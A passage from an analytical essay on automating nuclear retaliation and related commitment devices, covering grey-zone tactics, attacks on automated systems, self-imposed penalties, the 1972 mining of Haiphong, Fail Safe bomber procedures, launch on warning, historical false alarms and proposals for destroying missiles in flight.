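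The evidence is thin, however, because the account comes from a briefing by South Korea's intelligence service, and "automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders, not that a machine is involved. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the constitution North Korea later put online strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces. This fits with Kim delegating the decision to retaliate, but also with him wanting to keep it for himself. Even so, the reported wording is a reason to hope, rather than predict, that governments will be as conservative as the designer Wu describes.

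### Beyond the trigger and just below it

Wu does not discuss how large an attack the attacker will choose after accepting that retaliation is certain and fixed. If the retaliation is the same for a small attack as for a large one, the attacker will choose the large one.

The attacker in the last row of the table expects to lose 70 by waiting. He can instead make a limited strike worth 40 to him or an all-out one worth 50. His expected loss from automatic retaliation is 95 in both cases, so his net loss is 55 after the limited strike and 45 after the all-out one. Both are smaller than 70, so he attacks, and he chooses the all-out strike because a limited one would not reduce the retaliation.

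The defender could encourage the attacker to limit his strike by punishing small attacks less. If a limited strike brought a punishment of 80 instead of 100, its expected result would be −36, and the attacker would still strike but keep the attack limited. However, the lighter punishment would deter limited strikes less. A less frightened attacker, with S at 40, holds back when every attack brings a punishment of 100 but makes the limited strike when that strike brings only 80. The defender could instead keep the punishment for small attacks at 100 and raise it for large ones, but this requires more weapons and makes a false trigger of the larger response more destructive.

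Graduated punishment is also harder to automate, because the machine has to measure the attack, not just detect it, while explosions are destroying its sensors. The defender could leave that judgement to people by automating only a first response and keeping the remaining weapons under the leaders' control. The leaders could then threaten worse if the attack continued and offer to stop if it did not. But an enemy would again gain something by killing them, and the automatic system was meant to remove that incentive.

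An attacker can also use grey-zone actions, which are hostile acts deliberately kept below the level that would trigger retaliation. In the model, an attacker who does not dare to seize a prize worth 40 all at once might take ten steps worth 5 each, for a total of 50, without ever incurring C. The higher and clearer the trigger, the more easily he can tell how far to go.

Wu accepts that delegated retaliation would probably increase economic pressure, cyber interference, legal disputes and competing narratives. Wu considers this containment rather than instability, because rivalry moves into areas where states can still reverse what they have done. That is plausible for a trade embargo, but less convincing for a border that one side moves a few hundred metres at a time, or for cyber interference with the retaliation system itself.

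A defender could lower the trigger's threshold to catch these acts, or have it count many small ones together, but would then be more likely to answer an accident with missiles. Keeping the threshold vague would leave the enemy unsure how far it could go, but would conflict with the transparent, mutually recognised thresholds that Wu relies on for stability. It is more practical to meet small acts with ordinary forces and sanctions under human control. Automatic retaliation can then deter a large attack, though the defender must still pay to prepare for small ones.

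### Attacks on the machine

If killing leaders no longer helps, an attacker may target the launchers, sensors, power supply and data links that carry out the response. Wu concedes that destroying nearly all of this system would defeat any deterrent, automated or not. But the attacker would find it hard to know he had succeeded, because the equipment may be dispersed and duplicated, and a surviving part may fire without orders. Previously, he could expect hesitation after killing the leaders, even if he had missed some weapons. Wu argues that without that hope, he must destroy almost everything and be confident that he has.

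Under the model, he may need less confidence than that. With B at 40, C at 100 and S at zero, he strikes once he believes p is below 0.4. If p starts at 0.95 and he has a cyber weapon that either disables the whole system or does nothing, he needs only about a 58 per cent chance that it works. If he stood to gain 5 instead of 40, he would need to be about 95 per cent sure. Wu's reply is therefore good when the opponent has little to gain, but poor when he is bold or desperate.

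Duplication may also give less protection than it seems to. A hundred dispersed launch sites are hard to bomb, but if they all run the same program, one flaw may disable them all. And if the attacker wrongly believes that his cyber weapon has worked, he attacks, the system fires, and both sides suffer the outcome the system was meant to prevent.

Johnson describes ways to make an automated system fail in either direction. Cyber attacks before launch, swarms of drones and poisoned training data could stop it from firing when it should. Forged signals, long-term intrusions into its networks and false-flag operations, in which one party makes an attack look like another's work, could make it fire when it should not. Patell and Guest add that the two kinds of deception may differ in difficulty. An enemy may only have to jam a channel to hide a real attack, but may have to forge an authenticated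 message to invent one. With physical sensors such as radar or seismometers, the reverse may be true, since creating a false reading can be easier than suppressing every trace of a real attack. A defender who relies on physical evidence to avoid depending on vulnerable communications may therefore make false triggers easier to stage.

The country that expects the retaliation would have little reason to fake an attack, but a third party might. Strategists call it catalytic escalation when a third party sets two others fighting. The retaliation would not deter the third party, because the missiles would fall on the supposed attacker. C is therefore zero for the third party, and any gain from the war satisfies the inequality.

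Designers can guard against forgery by requiring evidence that is hard to fake, such as several nuclear explosions, and proof of who caused them. Each extra condition makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. Requiring a fourth independent signal with a 90 per cent detection rate, in addition to the first three, would reduce the chance of answering a real attack from 73 to about 66 per cent. People can also ask questions that nobody wrote into the trigger, such as who would benefit from the war. But if people can halt the retaliation, an enemy again has a small group to kill, deceive or frighten.

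### Retaliation that survives without a machine

Some countries can do without automation because they keep nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. A first strike cannot destroy these missiles, so it cannot reduce C, the cost of retaliation to the attacker. If the leader is killed, a successor also has time to take over and establish what happened before ordering a response, because the weapons will still be there the next day.

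Suppose that submarines and a clear line of succession keep p at 0.6 even after a decapitation strike. In the example with B at 40, C at 100 and S at zero, that is enough to deter the attacker. Automation would raise p to 0.95, but this would not deter this attacker any further, and it would add the risk of a false trigger. A country in this position has a strong case for leaving the decision to retaliate to people.

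Submarine crews still have to receive an order, and if the government has disappeared, they may not know whether to fire. Standing instructions can tell them. Britain's prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. Such a letter is a form of delegation, but the crew must still establish that the conditions hold and carry out the order. Wu's argument requires only that retaliation no longer need the leaders to be alive, so a hidden fleet with standing orders might be enough without any AI. The remaining case for a machine is a country that cannot afford such a fleet, cannot hide its weapons or does not trust its officers to fire. Such a country may also struggle to build reliable sensors.

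### Penalties that a country imposes on itself

Patell and Guest propose that the United States set up a self-executing penalty on itself for striking first. They call this automatic degradation, and their toy example is a switch that would cut the power to crucial military data centres on credible evidence of an American first strike. Retaliation threatens the enemy with a larger C, whereas this mechanism would reassure him and so reduce S.

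In the paper's model, an aggressive government gives up the chance to dominate its rival only if the penalty for domination is at least as large as the gain. If detection were imperfect, the penalty would have to be larger. With a 73 per cent chance of detection, a gain of 100 would require a penalty of about 137. Patell and Guest doubt that any politically acceptable penalty could match the gains that powerful AI might offer. They think a weaker commitment could still help, because a rival who is unsure whether the United States could or would dominate him may need only a little reassurance to hold back.

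False positives are as much of a problem here as in automatic retaliation. A faulty sensor could shut down the data centres when the United States had attacked nobody, and an adversary would have a motive to forge the evidence. The larger the penalty, the surer the country would want to be that nobody could manipulate the trigger. But the immediate damage would be to the country that had agreed to the mechanism, whereas a false trigger of automatic retaliation kills people in another country, which may strike back.

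A self-imposed penalty can also be reversible. Patell and Guest suggest locking the assets for a set period instead of destroying them, so that the owner could recover from a mistake. The damage from a retaliatory missile cannot be reversed. But making the penalty easier to undo also makes it less reassuring, since a lock that opens after a month may not satisfy a rival who fears permanent domination.

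The closest precedent that Patell and Guest find is the "snapback" in the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of significant non-performance. UN sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Punishment was the default, as in a fail-deadly system, but a government had to make the accusation, and the Council had time to stop the process.

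Patell and Guest are unsure whether a military version should include a similar way out. A powerful state might use it to escape the penalty, but without it a false positive could be disastrous. They also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, which would also depend on identifying an attack correctly. A simpler restriction would be to make missiles disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. This would depend only on the missile's location, which is easier to establish than who started a war.

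## The mining of Haiphong harbour in 1972

A sea mine also responds to a ship's location, regardless of who is on board or what they intend. In May 1972, in an operation code-named Pocket Money, the United States used mines to close Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, to ships from the Soviet Union, China and other countries with which it was not at war. Foreign captains were in roughly the position of Wu's attacker, because they could risk the punishment or avoid it but could not negotiate with the mines.

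North Vietnam had invaded the South at the end of March, and by early May the South Vietnamese army was close to collapse. American admirals had wanted for years to mine Haiphong. According to *Nixon's Trident*, a US Navy history (Sherwood, 2009), President Johnson's administration had refused because it doubted that mining would work and feared that China or the Soviet Union would intervene.

President Nixon could have used warships instead, but they would have had to stop each arriving vessel, and each time someone would have had to decide whether to shoot. According to *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor* (Greer, 1997), officials remembered how American and Soviet ships had confronted each other during the Cuban missile crisis, and they liked mines because the blockade would be "automatic and self-policing".

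### Two clocks and a magnetic sensor

On the morning of 9 May, nine aircraft from the carrier Coral Sea dropped 36 mines into the channel leading to Haiphong in about two minutes. The 12 in the inner channel were Mark 52 magnetic mines, which lie on the seabed and explode when they detect the change a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-070-1* notes that accounts differ on whether the other 24 were also Mark 52s or were Mark 36 Destructors, which were 500-pound bombs converted into mines with a kit.

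Planners expected to lose at least 30 per cent of the aircraft, and Roger Sheets, who commanded the raid, did not want a crew under fire to forget to arm its mines. Sherwood writes that Sheets had the mines set on the carrier so that any mine leaving an aircraft would become active. After take-off, crews could therefore no longer drop a mine harmlessly. The raid lost no aircraft, and three of the 36 mines failed to arm.

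A clock kept each mine inert for its first 72 hours. Nixon announced the operation on television while the aircraft were still over the harbour. In the speech, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he gave ships in port "three daylight periods to leave in safety". After that, ships would enter or leave at their own risk. A second clock would deactivate the mines after 180 days.

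Once the first timer ran out and the mines were armed, no American had to decide to fire on a ship. Greer mentions minefields that could be switched on and off remotely, but only as an idea for the future. The United States could reopen this channel only by sweeping it or waiting for the mines to expire. It had left the last chance to avoid an explosion to the ships' captains, as Schelling's strategist would have done.

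### Who left and who stayed

The day the deadline passed, the Pentagon said five ships had left, four Soviet and one British. AP (1972) listed 31 that remained, including 12 Soviet and five Chinese ships. A day later the Pentagon reported two or possibly three more departures (Getler, 1972, *Mines Divert More Ships, U.S. Reports*, Washington Post). The Navy's chronology, reprinted as HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, gives a final count of nine ships gone and 27 still there. All these figures fit a total of about 36. Later histories that say only five ships left probably repeat the first announcement, and Greer's statement that none left is almost certainly wrong.

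It was also uncertain when the mines became dangerous. The Pentagon said that they became active at 7 a.m. in Washington on 11 May, which was evening in Haiphong. According to the Navy chronology, the delay ended at nine the next morning. A captain who missed the announced deadline by a few hours may still have had a safe channel, but he could have found out only by sailing through it.

According to AP, another 25 ships, 13 of them Soviet, were heading for North Vietnam when the US laid the mines. Getler reported that five or six turned back towards Vladivostok, and the Navy chronology says that the Soviet and Soviet-bloc ships bound for Haiphong went elsewhere. North Vietnamese officials claimed that an East German freighter, the Frieden, had sailed through the minefield, but the commander of the US Seventh Fleet denied it in UPI's *Admirals Agree* (1972). Apart from that disputed case,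 Greer writes, no ship challenged the mines.

The accept-or-reject inequality explains why the inbound ships turned away. Suppose losing the ship would cost 100, and delivering the cargo to Haiphong was worth 3 more than unloading it in China (the figures are invented). The captain should enter only if he puts the chance of hitting a mine below 3 per cent. He had no way of estimating that chance, and with 33 working mines in a narrow channel, he had little reason to think it was so low. Greer considers the fear out of proportion to the actual threat, but even a small threat is enough to deter a captain who has so little to gain.

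The 27 ships that stayed are harder to explain. They were stuck for about 300 days, so if each idle day counted as a loss of 0.1, each ship lost 30. A captain who foresaw this should have been willing to accept a risk of up to 30 per cent to leave. But nobody knew how long the war would last. A captain who expected peace within a month would have weighed the minefield against a loss of only 3, and he could have made the same comparison again a month later. Repeating it would have kept him in port for most of a year, even though leaving early might have been the better choice.

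It does not explain why he stayed during the first three days, when leaving was safe. AP reported that the first five ships to leave were believed to have unloaded already, so some of the others may have stayed to deliver their cargo. Their owners, many of them communist governments, may also have ordered them to wait, or the captains may not have trusted the American timer.

People also helped the mines deter shipping. The Seventh Fleet's commander told UPI that his ships had warned approaching merchant vessels about the minefield, and that some had turned back. The people giving these warnings did not have to enforce them by firing.

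### Why Moscow did not break the blockade

The Soviet Union could have sent minesweepers. Newspapers reported rumours that two were approaching Haiphong, but a report of 12 May reproduced in The Battle of Kontum (1972) quotes an American spokesman as saying that the nearest were in port in Bangladesh and showed no sign of leaving. Reopening the channel would have meant sending Soviet naval forces into a war zone full of American ships. If American warships had blockaded the harbour instead, the Soviet Union would only have had to keep its freighters sailing and wait for an American officer to decide what to do.

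Automatic mines made Soviet restraint easier, but diplomacy probably mattered more. Nixon was due in Moscow on 22 May to complete agreements on nuclear arms, and in his speech he told the Soviet leaders that the two countries were close to success. He had also visited China in February. China and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals by then, and each had reason to avoid pushing the United States towards the other. The United States had also told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on 3 May that it intended to respond militarily to North Vietnam's terms.

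The timing supports this explanation. The Navy had been proposing to mine Haiphong since the mid-1960s, but Johnson judged the risk of a wider war too great. By 1972 relations among the three powers had changed, while the mines were no more automatic than those Johnson could have used.

Brezhnev called the planned measures unjustified on 6 May and hinted at serious consequences. Four days later the Soviet ambassador protested about bomb damage to four Soviet ships and the death of a sailor but, according to Greer, did not mention the mines. China made only token protests, neither country sent forces, and the summit took place on schedule. The ambassador's complaint suggests that the mines had one real advantage over the bombs, which had killed a sailor whose ship had not challenged anyone. As long as Soviet ships stayed away from the mines, Moscow had no deaths from them to respond to.

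### What the closed port did to North Vietnam

The United States closed the port to force Hanoi to negotiate, and it is much less clear how much the mines contributed to that. Sherwood reports that North Vietnam's total imports fell by 30 per cent and its exports stopped. Greer says that about 80 per cent of its supplies had come by sea. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, and if nothing more arrived by sea, deliveries by land must have risen from 20 to 70 per cent of the old total. North Vietnam would then have replaced more than half of what it had lost, even though American aircraft were bombing the railways and roads from China. Getler noted that the CIA believed most weapons and ammunition had always come overland. Fuel, however, came mainly through Haiphong and was harder to replace.

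Hanoi signed a peace agreement on 27 January 1973, more than eight months after the US laid the first mines. By then Nixon had softened his terms, accepting that North Vietnamese troops could stay in the South after a ceasefire. He had also won re-election and, in December, sent B-52s to bomb Hanoi and Haiphong. Greer concludes that mining alone would not have been enough, but leaves open whether bombing alone would have been.

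Sherwood gives the mines more credit. North Vietnam fired 200 anti-aircraft missiles at the B-52s on the first day of the December raids and only 23 on the eleventh, and Sherwood attributes the decline partly to the closed port. That is plausible, but American aircraft were also attacking the missile sites during those days, so the decline doesn't show how much the mines contributed.

The mines were better suited to deterring ships' captains than to forcing concessions from Hanoi. A captain only had to stay where he was or sail to another port, and he would lose his ship at once if he chose wrongly. Hanoi hoped to win the war, its losses built up slowly, and it could reduce them by finding other routes.

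### A solar storm and two American destroyers

On 4 August 1972, dozens of the mines exploded with no ship to set them off. Navy analysts suspected that a solar eruption had disturbed the Earth's magnetic field strongly enough to resemble the effect of a passing ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command says researchers have since confirmed this.

One event falsely triggered dozens of mines at once because their sensors, though separate, all measured the same thing. A sensor that detected propeller noise might have revealed the mistake. The consequences were slight because the mines exploded in empty water, destroying only themselves, and the Navy replaced them, whereas missiles with the same weakness would have flown to their targets.

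The mines also had no means of distinguishing American ships from others. On 17 July the destroyer USS Warrington set off two Mark 36s off the North Vietnamese coast. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-074-1* (2022) describes flooding so severe that the Navy scrapped the ship, although nobody was seriously hurt. Investigators found fragments of an American fuse in the wreckage. A pilot may have jettisoned the two live mines without telling anyone, but another account says the ship had ignored a warning about a known dumping area. Another destroyer, USS Hollister, set off two more mines about two weeks later and survived with lighter damage.

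Nixon's public warning could protect only people who knew where the mines were. It gave no protection against two mines that were not where the Navy thought they were, and it may not have helped a crew that never received the message.

### Clearing mines that were mostly dead

The Navy had planned from the start for the mines to be removed. It chose magnetic mines partly because they are easier to sweep. In reminiscences quoted by Sherwood, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of the minefield, "We deliberately laid it down so we could get it up." He added that he could have laid a field that nobody would ever have removed.

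The peace agreement required the United States to clear its own mines, and the clearance, Operation End Sweep, began on 6 February 1973. To sweep a magnetic mine, a ship or helicopter tows a device that imitates a passing target, so that the mine explodes behind the towing craft. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Mine Countermeasures* (1975) explains that modern mines had become so sensitive that the towing vessel might set them off. Even a helicopter could trigger some of them, and pilots off North Vietnam had orders not to fly too low.

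Nine aircraft had closed the channel in two minutes. End Sweep, the operation to clear the mines, lasted six months and involved 31 large helicopters and 47 ships, according to figures in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*. Those ships included destroyers for protection, and the mining campaign had by then covered much of the coast. After the helicopters had finished at Haiphong, volunteers sailed an old landing ship packed with buffer material up and down the channel eight times to prove that it was safe.

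The sweeping is believed to have set off only one mine, on 9 March, according to Wikipedia's *Operation End Sweep*. Greer says that most of the mines had already deactivated themselves on schedule and that clearing them was "actually unnecessary". "Unnecessary" is too strong if every mine had a 180-day clock. American aircraft laid more mines during the December bombing and flew their last mining mission on 16 January, so some mines could have remained live until the middle of July, just days before the sweepers left on 18 July.

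Still, Greer is probably right about the first mines, which had expired in November, and about most of those laid during the summer. But North Vietnam did not know which mines were dead. Captains would have had to avoid them all, and the port would have stayed closed until somebody convinced them that the channel was safe. The landing ship's eight voyages provided that assurance, which the timers inside the mines could not.

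The doubt also gave Washington something to bargain with. Greer writes that Washington held up the clearance when Hanoi delayed releasing American prisoners, and resumed it when the releases resumed. On 17 April it suspended the work again, accusing Hanoi of breaking the agreement, and did not restart it for two months. Greer doubts that anyone had planned to use the mines in this way. The two governments could bargain over the minefield as long as one of them knew how to remove it.

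The expiry date had given Nixon a similar choice during the war. Each mine acted without orders for up to six months. To keep the port closed for longer, he had to order aircraft to lay new mines, and he could have let the blockade lapse by doing nothing.

### The law on weapons that outlast control

Governments had tried to limit such weapons long before, in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which covers mines that explode on contact. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so if they miss. States also agree to protect peaceful shipping and to make their mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop monitoring the mines, they agree to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

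The convention does not require anyone to be able to stop a mine that is anchored in a permitted place. It prohibits laying contact mines off an enemy's ports only when the sole aim is to intercept commercial shipping, so a government can escape the prohibition by naming a second aim. Nixon's speech gave two aims, to prevent access to the ports and to stop North Vietnamese naval operations from them. Read literally, the convention also does not apply to the Mark 52, because a ship can set one off without touching it.

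Greer treats the Haiphong mining as lawful but morally uncomfortable, since its targets were mostly merchant ships. One defence is that a captain who sails in despite a warning chooses the explosion himself. Greer replies by comparing the mining to a terrorist who holds a bomb on an aircraft and harms nobody provided everyone obeys him. Few people would call the terrorist blameless, though Greer accepts that a state at war may have a just cause that the terrorist lacks. He suggests mines that would foul a ship's propellers instead of sinking it. These would make mistakes repairable but deter less. The captain in the earlier example would accept a 30 per cent risk for the same cargo if he stood to lose 10 instead of 100.

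A later treaty on landmines and booby traps, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, limits how long some mines can remain active. At least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it when a component such as a battery runs down. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

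The protocol exempts anti-ship mines at sea. Even without that exemption, the Haiphong mines would have exceeded its time limit, because they stayed live for 180 days. If they had met the one-in-1,000 standard by the time they expired, about 12 of the roughly 11,700 mines that the United States laid along the whole coast would still have worked. The danger to any one ship would have been small, but a captain would still have wanted the channel swept.

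Self-destruction removes a mine, whereas self-deactivation leaves it in place, looking as dangerous as before. Deactivation protects people who stray into a minefield, but people cannot tell from looking at the mines that it is safe to enter. A government that relies on the threat may prefer this uncertainty, because an enemy who knows when the mines expire can wait until then.

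## Nuclear missiles that cannot be recalled

Washington could let the Haiphong minefield lapse or send helicopters to clear it, but a government cannot recall a nuclear ballistic missile after launching it. The first American nuclear forces consisted of bombers, whose crews could return with their bombs still on board, so the Air Force could send the bombers up in response to warnings it did not fully trust.

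### Bombers that turned back unless ordered on

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. In October 1957 it began keeping some of them loaded with bombs, with crews ready to take off within 15 minutes, according to its official history (Strategic Air Command, 1991). By 1960 a third of its bombers and tankers were on alert. But the warning radars could give false alarms, so the command needed a way to launch its bombers without starting a war.

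The solution was a procedure called "Fail Safe", later known as positive control. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* contains a 1958 description of it. On a warning, the bombers take off and fly towards their targets. Each crew turns round at a point on the route set beforehand and goes home, unless it has received the "go" word by then.

In tests, 95 per cent of the aircraft received the go word. In a real war, about one bomber in twenty might therefore have turned back by mistake, and the Air Force hoped to reduce this with better communications. However, a radio failure could not cause an attack. The chief of staff was confident enough to order the command to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency, because they would still turn back unless they received the go word.

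Suppose a bomber flies at 800 kilometres an hour towards a target 7,000 kilometres away, and must turn back 2,000 kilometres short of it unless the president has sent the go word. He then has more than six hours after take-off to decide whether to attack. If he sends the go word, he has up to another two and a half hours to change his mind, but a recall order has to reach the crew, who will otherwise carry on to the target.

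### Why bombers could serve as a signal

Bombers could also show an enemy that the United States was ready to fight. In 1958 the command tested Head Start, an airborne alert that kept nuclear-armed B-52s continuously in the air over Canada and Greenland. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the crews received frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and only a special version of the message would commit them to combat. General Thomas Power, who led the command, wanted the Soviets to know about such flights and told Congress in 1959, "We must impress Mr. Khrushchev that we have it."

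During the Cuban missile crisis, the command dispersed its medium bombers, armed all its bombers with nuclear weapons and expanded the airborne alert. It returned to its normal posture on 20 November 1962, after the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles. Because the flights were costly and the government could add to them or stop them as the crisis changed, the flights could put pressure on Khrushchev while leaving him something to gain by backing down.

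The command also brought about 200 long-range missiles to alert during the crisis, but a missile on alert can do little until it is launched. After a launch, the other side has about half an hour before the warhead arrives and no reason to think the launch is only a warning.

Bombers had risks too. B-52s carrying nuclear bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and the United States ended the airborne alert after the second crash. A frightened opponent also might not have waited to see whether approaching bombers turned round.

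### From the president's order to the warhead

In *Loose Cannons*, the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair (2020) describes how an American launch order is sent. The president chooses an existing attack plan. A military centre, normally the Pentagon's war room, turns this choice into a message with codes that prove it is genuine and unlock the weapons, then sends it directly to the crews who will fire and to other command posts at the same time. Blair writes that the system's designers wanted to enable quick use rather than to block it.

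The missile crew then decodes the message, checks that it is authentic and launches. Analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas once allowed 11 minutes for these steps. In a collection of documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), Blair replies that by the early 1970s, when he was serving, a crew needed three minutes at most.

As Allen and Levin explain, the missile's engines burn for about five minutes, the missile coasts for another 20 to 25, and the warhead falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. A president who regrets the order has perhaps three minutes to stop the crews, compared with more than eight hours for the bomber.

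Around 1960, analysts for the US National Security Council, which advises the president, doubted that the country would launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone, and they thought it essential to avoid launching them on a false warning. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, reportedly told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he held the post, even if it had to buy 10,000 missiles to be sure enough survived an attack.

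### Launching before the attack arrives

The policy McNamara rejected is called launch on warning or launch under attack. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both as launching forces after detecting an attack and before the first warhead lands. Some officials used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waits for better confirmation. Either way, missiles in fixed silos leave before they can be destroyed.

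*The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, by the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024), traces the US policy of launch under attack to a fear that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to hit American silos. The Pentagon planned to move 200 new MX missiles around among 5,000 shelters so the Soviets would not know where to aim, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. The Pentagon instead put 50 in existing silos and adopted launch under attack as an "interim" measure, which is still in effect. In von Hippel's view, its main advantage is that it is cheap. Soviet archives later indicated that Soviet missiles had still not reached the feared accuracy in 1991.

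There is little time to respond to an attack. Von Hippel puts the flight time at 30 minutes for land-based missiles and 15 minutes for those launched from submarines. According to Blair, officers have three minutes to assess the warning. A 1975 RAND Corporation study estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

| Minutes | Attack from land | Attack from submarines |
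|---|---|---|
| Flight time of the attacking missiles | 30 | 15 |
| Assessing the warning | 3 | 3 |
| Getting American missiles to high altitude | 7 | 7 |
| Left for reaching the president and deciding | 20 | 5 |

The McDonnell Douglas analysts thought a launch would take 15 minutes, including the time to send and decode messages. If so, the president would have 12 minutes in the first case and none in the second.

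A government that waits out an attack can learn what happened before deciding whether to fire. Launch under attack requires the president to decide before there has been a nuclear explosion, the strongest evidence of an attack. A Pentagon review panel warned in 1970 that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was in progress without that evidence. Because the missiles cannot be recalled, any information that might change his mind has to reach him within the five or 20 minutes shown in the table.

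Supporters wanted the option to launch on warning for deterrence. An attacker who aims at silos cannot count on limiting the damage from retaliation if the silos may be empty when his warheads arrive, and he can be deterred without being certain that they will be. President Reagan's 1981 directive told the military not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners strongly uncertain about what the United States would do. The United States could therefore gain some deterrence merely from being able to launch early.

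William Odom, a military aide at the White House, argued in October 1979 that the option was useless as well as dangerous. He wrote that the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would strike Soviet silos that were already empty. General George Lee Butler, who later led US Strategic Command, said the planners had promised to destroy 80 per cent of the enemy's nuclear forces but could not do so after absorbing a first strike. He said they therefore built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching early.

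The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the most recent official statement that von Hippel cites, keeps the ability to launch under attack but denies that the United States relies on it for a credible response. Butler's account is a reason to doubt that this assurance would hold if a warning came in the middle of the night. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China was moving towards launch on warning.

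### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a month after Odom's memo, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers checked satellite and radar data, found that no sensor had detected a launch, and called off the alarm within minutes.

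On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and did not match those at other command posts. The sensors had detected no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

Robert Gates, a later CIA director, recounts in his memoirs that Odom once woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report more than 200 incoming missiles. Odom called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems showed no attack. The story fits the 1980 alarm better than the 1979 one, to which writers usually attach it, because the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning Washington time.

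Von Hippel quotes Blair as saying that the warning crews in the "two scariest episodes", which are probably these two, took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the prescribed three and were fired immediately. If officers had taken eight minutes to assess a real submarine attack, the president would have had no time left, according to the timings in the table. Firing the crews makes sense if speed matters most, but it also teaches their successors to hurry.

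In 1979 and 1980, the false information came from the computers that passed on the sensors' reports, so every screen that relied on those computers could be wrong at once. Engineers had hoped that different sensors would protect against such mistakes. The McDonnell Douglas analysts called the chance of two unlike warning systems giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal", and they may have been right about the sensors themselves.

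In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning to be false and told his superiors so within minutes, before ground radar could check the warning. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellites. Allen and Levin write that he "literally saved the world". That overstates the evidence, since Petrov did not control any missiles and the Soviet leaders might have waited for the radar. But they would have had very little time to decide, with their own warning centre reporting that an attack was under way.

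On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It resembled a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorise a launch. Within minutes they established that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the flight weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. Accounts differ on how many minutes Yeltsin had left to decide, and some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything.

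In each of the four cases, somebody found the mistake in less time than a land-based missile would have taken to fly from one country to the other. A president who had launched five minutes into the 1979 alarm would have learned, while his missiles were still in the air, that there was no attack.

### Destroying a missile after launch

In January 1984 a faulty guidance computer made it appear that an American Minuteman missile was preparing to launch itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* adds that the officer in charge later denied any real risk, although a procedure for using the truck already existed.

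In 1990, Frankel proposed a better option, a "destructive action link" that would let a government destroy its own missile in flight. The name plays on "permissive action links", the electronic locks that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Radar, satellites or sensors at the silo would detect the launch and alert a control centre, where someone with the authority to launch would decide whether to abort. If they chose to abort, the centre would send a coded signal by satellite, the missile would destroy itself or its warhead, and the government would tell the target country where to look for proof.

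The explosives on test missiles are simpler. According to von Hippel, a charge along the side of each rocket stage splits it open so that it loses power and falls into the sea. This works only while the engines are burning. Frankel thought that detecting a mistaken launch and deciding what to do could easily take longer than that, so he wanted to be able to destroy the warhead itself, high above the Earth.

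Deployed missiles still carry no such device, mainly because of the fear of sabotage that led Strategic Air Command to refuse one. General Power worried that people with inside knowledge could "dud" the weapons. Frankel also found that retired submarine commanders were uneasy about the added complexity but preferred his device to locks on their weapons, because a lock could prevent them from firing, while the device would act only after launch.

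Frankel answers the fear that an enemy could imitate the signal by calculating the odds. A code made of 32 random ones and zeros has about 4.3 billion possible combinations. If the missile accepts only 100 attempts, an enemy who guesses has about one chance in 43 million. Listening to earlier signals would not help, because a random number cannot be predicted from previous ones.

Theft of the codes is harder to rule out. Frankel suggests changing them regularly, storing them in separate places and splitting each one so that a thief would need several pieces. His last safeguard is a second signal, the "disable code", which permanently switches off the missile's ability to receive an abort order. A president who had irrevocably decided to fight could send it to remove the risk of sabotage. The president would then decide when the missile could no longer be recalled, rather than engineers designing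 it to be unrecallable from launch.

But the disable code does not protect a missile launched on warning. Because the warning may be false, the receiver has to stay on for some 20 minutes so that the missile can be aborted. If the warning is true, an enemy with a stolen code has those 20 minutes to use it. The enemy could also threaten to destroy more cities unless the president called the missiles off, a threat that would be pointless if nobody could stop them.

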